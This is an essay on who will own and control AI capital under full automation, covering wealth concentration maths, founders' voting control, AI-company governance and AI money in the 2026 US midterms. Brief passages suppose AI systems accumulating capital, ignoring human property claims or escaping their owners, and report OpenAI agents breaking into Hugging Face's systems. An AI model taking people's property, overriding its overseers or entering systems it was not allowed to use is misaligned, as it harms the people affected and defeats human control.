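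The identity assumes that a dollar of capital earns the same for everyone. Growiec and colleagues use a similar calculation but separate AI from other capital, because they expect AI ownership to be the most unequal of all. Suppose the 90 percent of national income that goes to capital is split equally between AI and other capital, and the group with 20 percent of wages owns 3 percent of other capital but only 0.5 percent of AI. That group then receives 3.6 percent of national income instead of 4.7 percent.

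Growiec and colleagues also allow for foreign owners, which matters for most of the world. If foreigners own all the AI that a country uses, its returns leave the country, however equally its citizens share everything else. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to the citizens whether those returns go to foreigners or to AI systems acting for themselves. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay expected AI systems to end up with nearly everything, since they would know before any human which new kinds of capital to buy, in which case even Anthropic's founders would lose out.

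### Whom the authors have in mind

The main authors seldom say how many owners they expect, and their descriptions don't match:

| Source | Who the owners are | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Laine | People with substantial capital when AI replaces labor; in the worse case, AI trillionaires | Anything from a few people to a large minority |
| Drago and Laine | AI laboratories, the states they are in, and suppliers of raw materials, chips, robots and power | A few organizations |
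| Trammell and Patel | Whoever is richest at full automation, then saves and invests most effectively, and their heirs | Many at first, fewer later |
| Carvalho | A few AI companies that buy up land, energy and suppliers with government backing | A few companies |
| "Permanent underclass" talk | Future oligarchs, but not people who are merely well off | Very few |
| Astral Codex Ten | Today's billionaires, or possibly everyone alive today | 3,000 to 8 billion |

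Some of the disagreement arises because some writers count organizations and others count people. A handful of companies can control AI while millions of people own those companies. Amazon and Google, for example, are Anthropic's largest outside investors, and both have a wide range of shareholders. Drago and Laine mainly care about who makes the decisions, so "a few organizations" is a sensible answer for them, but it doesn't show how many people would receive the income.

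The owners Laine imagines range from a trillionaire to families whose standing goes back to an uncle on OpenAI's technical staff. Anthropic's 5,300 employees make the second case plausible. An ownership class with many such families would be small compared with the population but far too large for its members to all know one another.

In Silicon Valley the same worry became a joke about having only so many years to escape the "permanent underclass." Alexander traces it to essays including Laine's and Trammell and Patel's, and answers it in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He observes that the people spreading it are already comfortable, not poor, and fear that only those far richer than themselves will have a good life after AI takes over.

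Alexander thinks the future will most likely bring either human extinction or abundance for everyone, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between where oligarchs capture the gains. He argues that ordinary people would be fine even then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, and Alexander reasons that if Amodei came to own whole galaxies, an ordinary person would at worst receive a moon. He would rather people spent these years trying to improve the future than trying to secure a larger share of the wealth for themselves.

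This is good advice for a well-paid engineer, but it doesn't answer Laine, who worried more about power than comfort. Someone living on a moon that Amodei gave away depends on Amodei's generosity. Alexander also doesn't argue for how thin the strip is.

He half-jokingly offers a proof that the last chance to get rich must also be the last chance to change the world, because anyone who could change it later could find a way to get paid for it. But his own best example counts against this, since Saint Veronica, he writes, is still famous for handing Jesus a cloth, even though nobody paid her for it.

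In an earlier reply to Laine, Alexander supposes that everyone receives $50,000 a year from the government and that investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment would have $25 million at the start of the second year. A thousand years later, the main divide could be between the 8 billion people alive today, who had all that time to invest, and everyone born afterward. The ownership class would then include people who now own nothing.

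That result requires small savers to get roughly the same returns as large ones. Sound Ventures and the people who bought Anthropic shares on the first morning of trading did not get similar returns. The result also requires the payments to start before the fastest growth ends and to be large enough that people can save some of the money.

### A thousand owners or a majority

The number of owners matters politically because each owner has only one vote, however much capital they own. If 1,000 people owned nearly all AI capital, a government could tax them heavily without losing many votes. To resist the tax, they would have to rely on money, allies or the threat of moving their investments. But 1,000 people with the same interest can coordinate more easily than the millions who would gain from the tax.

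If 10 percent of voters owned AI capital, they would be much harder to tax than a much smaller group. In the United States, the richest tenth of households already owns about 93 percent of shares. This tenth includes surgeons, lawyers and retired managers in every congressional district, and a party that lost all of them would struggle in a close election. Their presence protects billionaires, because a tax that hits both will have millions of opponents. A government can try to separate the billionaires from the rest by exempting the first few million dollars of every fortune.

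If most voters owned capital, a majority might defend it against taxation. More than half of Americans already own some shares, but most of these shareholders own so little that they would gain from a tax on dividends if the government divided the money equally among households. If the tax took a tenth of all dividends, then by Trammell and Patel's figures for 2023, the 40 percent of households just below the top tenth would pay 6 percent of the tax and receive 40 percent of the money, or nearly $7 for every dollar they paid. The poorer half would receive $50 for every dollar. Counting pensions would lower both numbers, but most shareholders would still gain.

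If voters simply followed this arithmetic, wealth taxes would be more common. Alexander notes that powerful American politicians have fought hard for one and keep losing. He thinks voters may become less generous to the rich once capitalism no longer needs human effort and the rich are "immortal unemployed plutocrats." He considers it pretty likely that governments will step in. Trammell and Patel also think redistribution should become easier in a democracy, partly because people regard inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Both predictions assume that voters' opinions will still decide what the government does.

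## Whether ownership keeps concentrating

A country could begin full automation with millions of capital owners and end up with a few hundred. Trammell and Patel think something like this will happen unless governments redistribute capital, because the families that save most and invest best will own a growing share of it.

### How small differences grow

Trammell and Patel start from a case in which inequality doesn't change. In this case, all income comes from capital, nobody suffers a sudden loss, and everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return. All fortunes then grow at the same rate, so a family with ten times its neighbor's wealth still has ten times as much a century later. They suggest the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95.

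They doubt that saving and returns would stay equal. Take two families with equal fortunes that both earn 25 percent a year. The first spends 5 percent of its wealth each year and the second spends 10 percent, so their fortunes grow by 20 and 15 percent. After n years, the ratio between them is:

(1.20 ÷ 1.15)^n

The ratio is 8.4 to 1 after 50 years and about 70 to 1 after 100. At year 50, the second family has more than 1,000 times its original fortune, but its share of the two families' combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 11 percent. The result would be the same if both families spent equally and the first earned 5 points more. In the past, extra capital lowered returns and raised wages, which limited this process. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove that limit.

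Even then, concentration takes time. Suppose some families start with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows 20 percent a year while everyone else's grows 15 percent. They would need about 108 years to own half. The forecast therefore holds only if the gap is wider or lasts for generations.

Patel later discussed with Trammell and Imas whether anybody would keep accumulating wealth for that long. Imas thought most people would eventually have enough, and that the great industrialists had wanted admiration and built libraries. Patel answered that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but prefers to let it build data centers. Trammell argued that wealth would keep concentrating even if only a few people never had enough, because they would save more than everyone else and own most of the wealth in the long run. Imas didn't dispute this, though he expected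 rich people to spend more if returns fell.

### Better returns and fewer newcomers

Rich investors can also earn higher returns, because some investments have fixed costs. Suppose a team that can judge private AI companies costs $2 million a year. That is 0.02 percent of a $10 billion fund but 20 percent of a family's $10 million, which would cancel even a very high return. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the best returns between 1980 and 2010.

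AI might make good investment advice cheap, which would help small savers. Trammell and Patel think the gap will probably survive anyway, partly because large investors can buy into private companies early. Trammell sounded more hopeful in the later conversation, telling Patel that private firms account for well under 20 percent of the total value of US companies, excluding the smallest ones. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would become easier. If he is right, the case for ever-growing inequality depends mostly on unequal saving.

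New founders currently interrupt the growth of old fortunes. A successful start-up takes customers from established firms, and part of its value goes to people who contributed ideas and work instead of money. At Anthropic, co-founders and employees held about a quarter of the company at the offering price, or $371 billion of a total that Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts at about $1.5 trillion. Trammell and Patel expect self-made fortunes to disappear once AI systems can found companies, because the entrepreneurs will then be capital that somebody owns. The share that now goes to founders and employees would go to investors instead.

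For a similar reason, poor countries would lose their means of catching up. They have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. If production no longer needs workers, a country with a tenth of another's capital per person will continue to have roughly a tenth of the other's income per person. Oil and minerals would help only a little at first, since natural resources account for around 5 percent of the world's income.

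### Heirs and trusts

Most young people today start with little capital, earn wages, and save part of their pay for old age. Without wages, children would have only what their parents gave them, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect parents to respond by putting more money into trusts that stop descendants from spending it quickly. AI trustees might also follow a founder's instructions more reliably than human trustees.

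Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. US law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. A foundation that earned 20 percent could obey that rule and still grow by about 15 percent.

Large families can reduce concentration by dividing inheritances among more heirs. In the earlier example, the faster family has 3.6 times as much as the slower one after 30 years. If four children split the larger fortune equally and an only child inherits the smaller one, the only child is richer than any of the four. A fortune stays undivided if a trust holds it permanently or its owner never dies. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI to solve aging, which would leave few inheritances to divide.

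### The Kelly rule

A family that saves a lot can still fall behind by taking too much or too little risk. Under the Kelly rule, an investor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm reflects how gains and losses multiply, so an investor who loses half her money must double what is left to recover.

Suppose that once a year she can bet any fraction f of her wealth at even odds, with a 60 percent chance of winning. Each year the expected logarithm of her wealth changes by:

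0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.2. Over 100 years, $1 turns into:

| Fraction bet each year | Average over all possible outcomes | With 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.20 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $50 | $7.50 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

Betting everything gives by far the highest average, but that average comes entirely from the nearly impossible case of 100 wins in a row. Almost everyone who tries it goes broke within a few years.

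Trammell and Patel rely on a mathematical result that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, the people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly own almost everything, given enough time. More cautious families fall behind, and reckless ones go broke. If the rich also have access to better investments, the winners come only from those who started out richest. Trammell and Patel suggest that anyone else who cares about rank take unusually large risks. They will probably lose everything, but they have no other hope of catching up.

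The rule requires an investor to know the odds, which is hard when the economy is changing quickly. If the true chance of winning is 50 percent, the investor who bets 20 percent each year has 13 cents left of her dollar after 50 wins and 50 losses.

### How fortunes break up

Old fortunes haven't taken over the economy. Trammell attributes this to heirs squandering them or foundations spending them. Patel adds that before index funds, even careful families could hardly invest in everything. A very small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created today, so the Rockefellers' heirs, for example, could easily have missed it.

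Today's capital also needs more attention than land did. Trammell and Patel cite an older rule of thumb that capital in general lost 5 to 10 percent of its value a year. Albrecht's figure for AI hardware is 30 percent. At that rate, heirs who lived on the income from their chips and never replaced them would have 3 percent of the original value left after ten years.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the blogger Beren points out that Europe's landowners owned most of the capital and controlled politics when industrialization began, and that industry's need for huge investments should have favored them. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, even in many countries that industrialized peacefully.

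Beren explains that factories and railways were new kinds of capital, which earned much more than farmland. Many industrialists began with a small loan for one factory or mine and reinvested the profits, so they didn't need much of the landowners' money. They also knew more than the landowners about what land could earn. Suppose a landlord rents out a field for 100 a year, and an industrialist could earn 1,000 by building a mill there. A landlord who knew this could demand most of the 1,000, but one who understood only farming might ask for 150, and the industrialist could spend the rest on another mill.

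Beren expects human owners to lose out to AI systems in the same way, because the AI systems will understand the new economy better. If established owners lose 1 percent of their wealth to newcomers in each round of growth, their share of the total halves after 69 rounds. Beren thinks established owners capture less than half of new value, so the decline could be much faster. But the calculation assumes that no wealth passes from newcomers back to established owners. If established owners also gained 1 percent of the newcomers' wealth each round, perhaps by buying into their companies, each group would end up with half.

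Some of Beren's readers disputed the history. One argued that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors, since nobles made up roughly 2 percent of Europe's population in the eighteenth century and very few people there now live on inherited land. Neither gave figures for the typical landowning family.

When the landowners declined, industrialists took their place, and most people still didn't become owners. New kinds of capital can therefore ruin particular families while leaving ownership just as concentrated. This is a serious problem for Laine's claim that today's rich will keep a permanent lead, but a smaller one for the forecast that a few people will own nearly everything.

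Whether AI systems outwit their owners depends largely on whether the systems are loyal to them. One reader argued that people with loyal AI advisers would have no disadvantage. It would be as if aristocrats who owned 80 percent of the land had also had 80 percent of the industrialists working to enrich them. Trammell and Patel assume such loyalty when they write that the best AI systems will make everyone's investment decisions.

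### What AI's new rich have given away

Owners can also choose to give their fortunes away. Trammell and Patel assume in their forecast that the rich won't become "unprecedentedly philanthropic," but Anthropic's co-founders pledged in January to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Amodei had just written that he worried about wealth concentration that would "break society," according to Fortune (2026).

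By late November, Canelakes could describe three large sources of gifts connected with Anthropic:

| Source | Approximate value | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' personal shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Pledges are revocable, with no dates or recipients; the founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company has contributed the shares but has announced no timetable for gifts |
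| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $76 billion at $95 a share | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring |

The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so shares moved into it don't yet belong to anyone else. Much less has reached charities. Anthropic promised $50 million to nonprofits around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other organizations. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship program. Separately, AI workers gave $40 million to improve the lives of farm animals, according to *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026).

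Small gifts in 2026 are weak evidence of whether the founders will keep their word, because the money is new and sales restrictions still apply. Earlier technology fortunes are better evidence. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million of Amazon stock in 2026, less than 0.3 percent of his stake (John, 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*).

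Some billionaires have given away much more, including George Soros, who has donated an estimated 76 percent of his fortune, according to Lake (2026) in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*. The pledge asks rich people to give at least half of their wealth to charity. Warren Buffett, who helped start it, promised more than 99 percent in *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010). But by one count, 13 of the 22 American signers who had died had given away less than half, although some of their estates were still unsettled.

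A single large gift also delays compounding without stopping it. In the example of the two families, giving away half its wealth sets the faster-growing family back by only 16 years, and giving away 80 percent sets it back by 38. To stop gaining on the slower family, the faster-growing one would have to give away about 4 percent of its wealth every year.

Growth in a company's value can quickly replace what its owners give away. In January, Forbes estimated that each of Anthropic's founders was worth $3.7 billion. At the November offering price, each was worth about $20 billion, so a founder who gave away 80 percent would still have had more than in January. However, the January estimate was already out of date, because investors were discussing a price nearly twice as high.

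### Whether property rights last

A family's wealth in 100 years depends on whether others still recognize its property claims. Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but says several of those premises are unstated and unlikely. One is that everyone will respect private property forever and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. He finds this premise especially odd in an essay that recommends heavy wealth taxes, which he regards as a mild way of not respecting property.

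Mowshowitz's larger objection is that AI systems would end up with the capital. If the law lets them own property, the ones told to earn the highest returns will accumulate nearly all of it. If it doesn't, they will have trouble doing business. They could also agree to respect one another's property while taking people's, just as rich groups without power have often had theirs taken. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, also expects the human share of capital to fall to zero. Kulveit mocks people who accept that their labor will lose its value but trust that their AI shares will buy galaxies.

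Other critics argue that a property title is only a record that a government enforces. An AI system more powerful than any government could ignore it, as the Spanish ignored the Aztecs' claim to their gold. Even a benevolent system might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

Defenders of the assumption reply that AI systems may follow their developers' written rules and national law, as a good employee does. The officials and business leaders overseeing them would often be rich, and a rapid change might leave no time to replace the existing system. So it is plausible that property survives. But the same overseers could rewrite other people's claims in their own favor, so small shareholders have less reason for confidence than the overseers do. Trammell and Patel only explore what follows if Piketty's model fits an automated economy.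 The objections don't refute their arithmetic, but they make it much less likely to describe the real future.

Owners can also lose their property to an ordinary government. Beren's readers mention conquest, land reform and communism among the things that ended old fortunes. King Philip IV of France owed money to the Knights Templar, a medieval religious order. He had them arrested in 1307, and the pope dissolved the order five years later. Trammell and Patel use the Templars as an example of great investors whose knowledge would be worthless today, but outdated knowledge didn't cause their fall.

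A few dominant AI companies would be an obvious target for seizure. Patel mentions that the US government threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, and thinks such threats would be harder to make if no laboratory were clearly ahead. Trammell and Patel advise investors to prefer capital that they can move to another country, which rules out most power stations. Seizure would not necessarily spread ownership, because a government could keep what it takes. But even a 1 percent annual risk of seizure would leave a family with only about a one-in-three chance of keeping its fortune for the 108 years in the earlier example.

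## How shares become command of a company

Whoever holds the control rights in a company chooses its directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. A family without those rights can own shares for a century and never decide what the company does. At several leading AI companies, most of the profits belong to people who can't choose the directors. If AI makes owners rich, millions of people may therefore share the income while only a few gain control that could become political power.

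### Ten votes a share

Founders often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns all of a company's ten-vote shares, which make up a fraction e of its stock, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. Her part of the votes is:

10e ÷ (10e + 1 − e)

If a shareholder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, she has a majority of the votes when she owns more than one eleventh of the stock, or about 9.1 percent. With 13 percent of the stock, she has 60 percent of the votes, so the people who own the other 87 percent can't outvote her even if they all agree.

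Three companies that develop leading AI models have such shares: Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. The figures for Meta and Alphabet are for April 2026 and come from Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). SpaceX's votes come from its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a prospectus for its June listing, and the size of Elon Musk's stake comes from The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026).

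| Company | Who controls it | Part of the votes | Part of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | 52.7% | about 6% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4% | up to 48.4% |

Meta fits the formula almost exactly. Zuckerberg holds 99.8 percent of its ten-vote shares, which generally turn into one-vote shares when he sells them. He could sell nearly a third of his stake and still outvote everyone else. A founder can also keep the votes on shares he gives to charity. Zuckerberg votes about 640,000 shares owned by a research organization he funds, although he has no financial interest in them.

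Meta's other shareholders mostly want to change this. A 2026 proposal to end unequal voting received 26.5 percent support, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favor.

Alphabet's founders control it with an even smaller part of the stock because the company also has nonvoting shares. If half of a company's shares carry no votes, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only 4.5 percent of the stock for a majority. Alphabet pays its executives and outside directors in nonvoting shares, so it can issue more stock without weakening the founders' control. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on a website for investors, asks for one vote per share within about seven years. It can't pass while both founders, Page and Brin, oppose it. But neither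 has a majority alone, so the other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed.

### Musk's position at SpaceX

Musk owns a much larger part of his company than Zuckerberg does, but the 48.4 percent figure overstates what he already owns. About 1.3 billion of his shares become fully his only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. He can already vote them, according to Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX*. Without those shares and another 350 million he has options to buy, his stake is about 36 percent.

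SpaceX's charter also lets Musk keep control while owning much less of the company. Holders of the ten-vote shares, called class B, elect 51 percent of the directors for as long as a single class B share exists. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. The company has about 13 billion shares of all kinds, and other people hold roughly 0.6 billion class B shares. Musk could therefore sell until he owned less than 5 percent of the company and still choose most of the board, provided he kept more class B shares than everyone else combined. Class B shares keep their ten votes in certain transfers within a family, so his heirs could inherit control too.

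Control also affects when other shareholders receive money. SpaceX has never paid a dividend and doesn't plan to for the foreseeable future, so an investor who wants cash has to sell shares. Its charter also lets Musk own competing businesses and take opportunities to them. If he owned 48 percent of one company and all of another, and moved an opportunity worth $1 billion from the first to the second, he would gain $520 million and the first company's other shareholders would lose the same amount. People who control a company can therefore end up with more of the income than their original shares entitled them to.

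There is a reasonable case for giving a founder this much control. Musk told The Economist that he needs it to focus on projects that take five to ten years, since public companies face pressure to produce good quarterly results, and Barchart's writer agrees. In August, SpaceX shares fell after the company reported higher AI spending than investors had expected, but Musk was free to keep spending. That freedom helps shareholders if his judgment is good, but they can't replace him if it is bad.

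### Boards that investors don't choose

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI's board and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft owned about 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. Microsoft therefore had a slightly larger claim on the profits than the Foundation, but no power to appoint directors.

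Accounts differ on who can dismiss the directors whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints. Delaware's attorney general described the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors as exclusive, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, found that only the Foundation can appoint directors but that others can also dismiss them. The difference may matter little in practice, because the Foundation would choose any replacements.

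A bigger problem is that the two boards consist of nearly the same people. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. OpenAI promised to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board within a year. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI still hadn't named one, although the Foundation had added two people to both boards. The Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board, which could fulfill the promise if he stays off the company's.

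The Foundation has the legal power to remove the directors who employ Altman. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board less control if the company can't run without the people who support him.

Anthropic gives power over its board to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees choose and dismiss some of the directors at first and, in stages, a majority of them. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic listed on the stock market three years after that description, and companies often adopt a new charter when they list, so these terms may have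 changed.

Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they can still influence it because it also needs the computing power from their data centers. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI.

Founders can also gain influence over other companies through their own company's investments. Alphabet reported in August that it held about 551 million SpaceX shares, worth roughly $94 billion at the end of June, according to Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Is Everywhere* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists a Google executive among SpaceX's directors. Alphabet's managers decide how to vote the SpaceX shares, and Page and Brin can choose the directors who oversee those managers, even though most of the stake's value belongs to Alphabet's other shareholders.

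OpenAI and Anthropic complicate the claim that whoever owns AI capital will command it, because a foundation director or a trustee may have a large say over a company without receiving any of its profits. The public still has little control, since a small group makes the decisions.

### Who votes a saver's shares

Suppose a teacher has $50,000 in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, and $1,000 of that is invested in Meta. If Meta pays a dividend, her fund receives the money and her savings grow. But the fund owns the shares, so she doesn't get a ballot when Meta elects directors. The company that manages the fund usually votes instead.

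BlackRock, one of the largest fund managers, reported in 2024 that it managed about 158 million Meta shares and could vote 91 percent of them itself. It could also vote 90 percent of the Alphabet shares it managed. Vanguard reported voting power over very few of its Alphabet shares because its funds formally keep the votes, but people acting for the funds cast them, not savers. Both managers have begun to let some investors choose among general voting policies, which gives those investors much less power than deciding who runs Meta would.

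The founder's extra votes further reduce the influence of the teacher's savings. In April 2026, BlackRock held 6.2 percent of Meta's stock but only 2.8 percent of the votes. Zuckerberg would win a vote even if every fund manager opposed him.

Fund managers have more influence at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, where each share has one vote and nobody holds a majority. At these companies, a few large managers can decide a close election for directors by using votes that come from tens of millions of people's savings. This shifts some power from founders to fund managers rather than to savers.

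Pension funds work in a similar way. A retired teacher with a traditional pension has no vote at the companies her fund invests in. Pension officials or the managers they hire vote instead. Some of these officials are elected, such as New York State's comptroller, who oversees the state's pension fund. Retirees and other voters can therefore put some pressure on these officials, although few people choose a comptroller for his views on AI companies.

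### What can restrain a controller

Some of those officials tried to change SpaceX's rules before it listed. In May 2026, the New York State and New York City comptrollers and California's public employee pension fund sent a letter with six objections, according to The Texas Lawbook. Their objections included Musk's permanent extra votes and the limits on removing him. They complained that Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself, according to Fortune (2026). In June, the Council of Institutional Investors warned that people who bought the ordinary shares would have "little or no voice" in running the company (CII, 2026).

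SpaceX kept the main terms, and its listing still set a record. An investor who dislikes a company's rules can refuse to buy, but this restrains the founder only if enough other investors refuse too. Index funds can't easily refuse, because they generally have to buy whatever is in the index they track.

Directors are another possible check. Stock exchanges normally require most of a company's directors to be independent of it. SpaceX can claim an exemption because Musk controls more than half the votes, and it said before listing it would use some of the exemptions available to such companies. Most of Meta's directors are independent, but Zuckerberg can vote any of them out.

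Lenders can restrain a founder who has borrowed against his shares, since they can take the shares if he doesn't repay. Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million, or 3.5 percent, of his ten-vote shares. If his lenders took the pledged shares and sold them as one-vote shares, he would still have just under 60 percent of the votes. Lenders would have much more power over a founder who had pledged most of his stake.

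Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf, for example for letting the controlling owner profit at its expense. This should protect small investors, since one person with a few shares could bring a case that benefits everyone. But Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, passed a law in 2025 that lets listed companies set a minimum holding of up to 3 percent of the shares for bringing such a suit. SpaceX set the minimum at 3 percent, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. More than 10 million people with $5,000 each in shares would have to join together to meet it, while Alphabet could meet it alone with its stake of about 4 percent.

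Shareholders challenged a similar ownership threshold for lawsuits at another Texas company, and a federal district court found it enforceable. Even a plaintiff with enough SpaceX shares would find it hard to win. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, so the plaintiff would generally have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. SpaceX also bars shareholders from suing as a group and sends most disputes to a Texas business court. It admits that parts of this arrangement are untested, so courts may strike some of it down.

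SpaceX makes it almost as hard to put a proposal to a shareholder vote. The proposer must have held at least 3 percent of the voting shares for at least six months and must ask for support from holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Musk holds about 82 percent of the votes, so nobody can meet that requirement without asking him.

At OpenAI, a limit on shareholders' power has held. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, and Delaware's attorney general required directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays. The committee's questions had also delayed other models, and Kolter said nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

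This is good evidence that people without a financial stake can slow down a company that wants to sell its product, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious fight, because the company didn't resist. The committee also consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the committee knew about the earlier security failures that led to the attack.

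The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for commitments that protect the committee's power. They could take OpenAI to court if it broke those commitments, so the committee's power doesn't depend on investors' goodwill. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's powers and the Foundation's right to choose directors will survive a stock market listing.

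## How owners' money influences elections and policy

People who control AI companies can turn money into political influence by paying for election advertising, hiring lobbyists, employing former officials, taking government jobs themselves, or buying newspapers and social networks. Their spending is usually much easier to identify than its results. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are a useful case because groups that campaign for or against congressional candidates must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

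### AI money in the 2026 midterms

American companies can't give their own money to candidates for Congress, but they can pay for unlimited advertising about them. They mostly do this through super PACs, which may raise and spend any amount if they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) used FEC filings to count $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

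Most of the money came from two opposing networks. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic announced $20 million for a nonprofit affiliated with the network, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026).

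Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the company's gifts on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The gifts can still help indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for the policy work, other donors' money can go to campaign ads. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* gives totals for each camp up to 11 November. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* adds a second Leading the Future committee for Republicans, which spent $2.5 million on one race. Together they give these figures:

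| Spender | What it wants | Spent on candidates for Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Lighter regulation | $38.5 million |
| Public First network | Stronger regulation | $26.8 million |
| Company committees of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic | Varies | $2.4 million |

White's total is higher partly because it includes smaller groups, such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. Meta has concentrated on state elections, which FEC filings don't cover. The New York Times reported in February that Meta planned to spend $65 million on those elections. By 22 June, the website *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had traced only $1.9 million to Meta.

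A lot of Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. In April the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It spent $38.5 million on candidates for Congress and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Some of the remaining $80 million or so went to state races, such as Florida's race for governor, and some to running costs. The network includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, and it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

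### What the campaign money bought

The two camps fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law. In the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, Public First's network spent $15.0 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat didn't gain Leading the Future an ally. One observer, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), thought Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result because it knew it wasn't responsible. Bores said that the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI as an issue.

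Leading the Future did worse in the competitive November race on which it spent the most. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points.

Otherwise, the network mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By PaidForPolitics' count, 69 percent of the group's money in decided races backed the winner, and nearly all the rest went to the South Carolina race.

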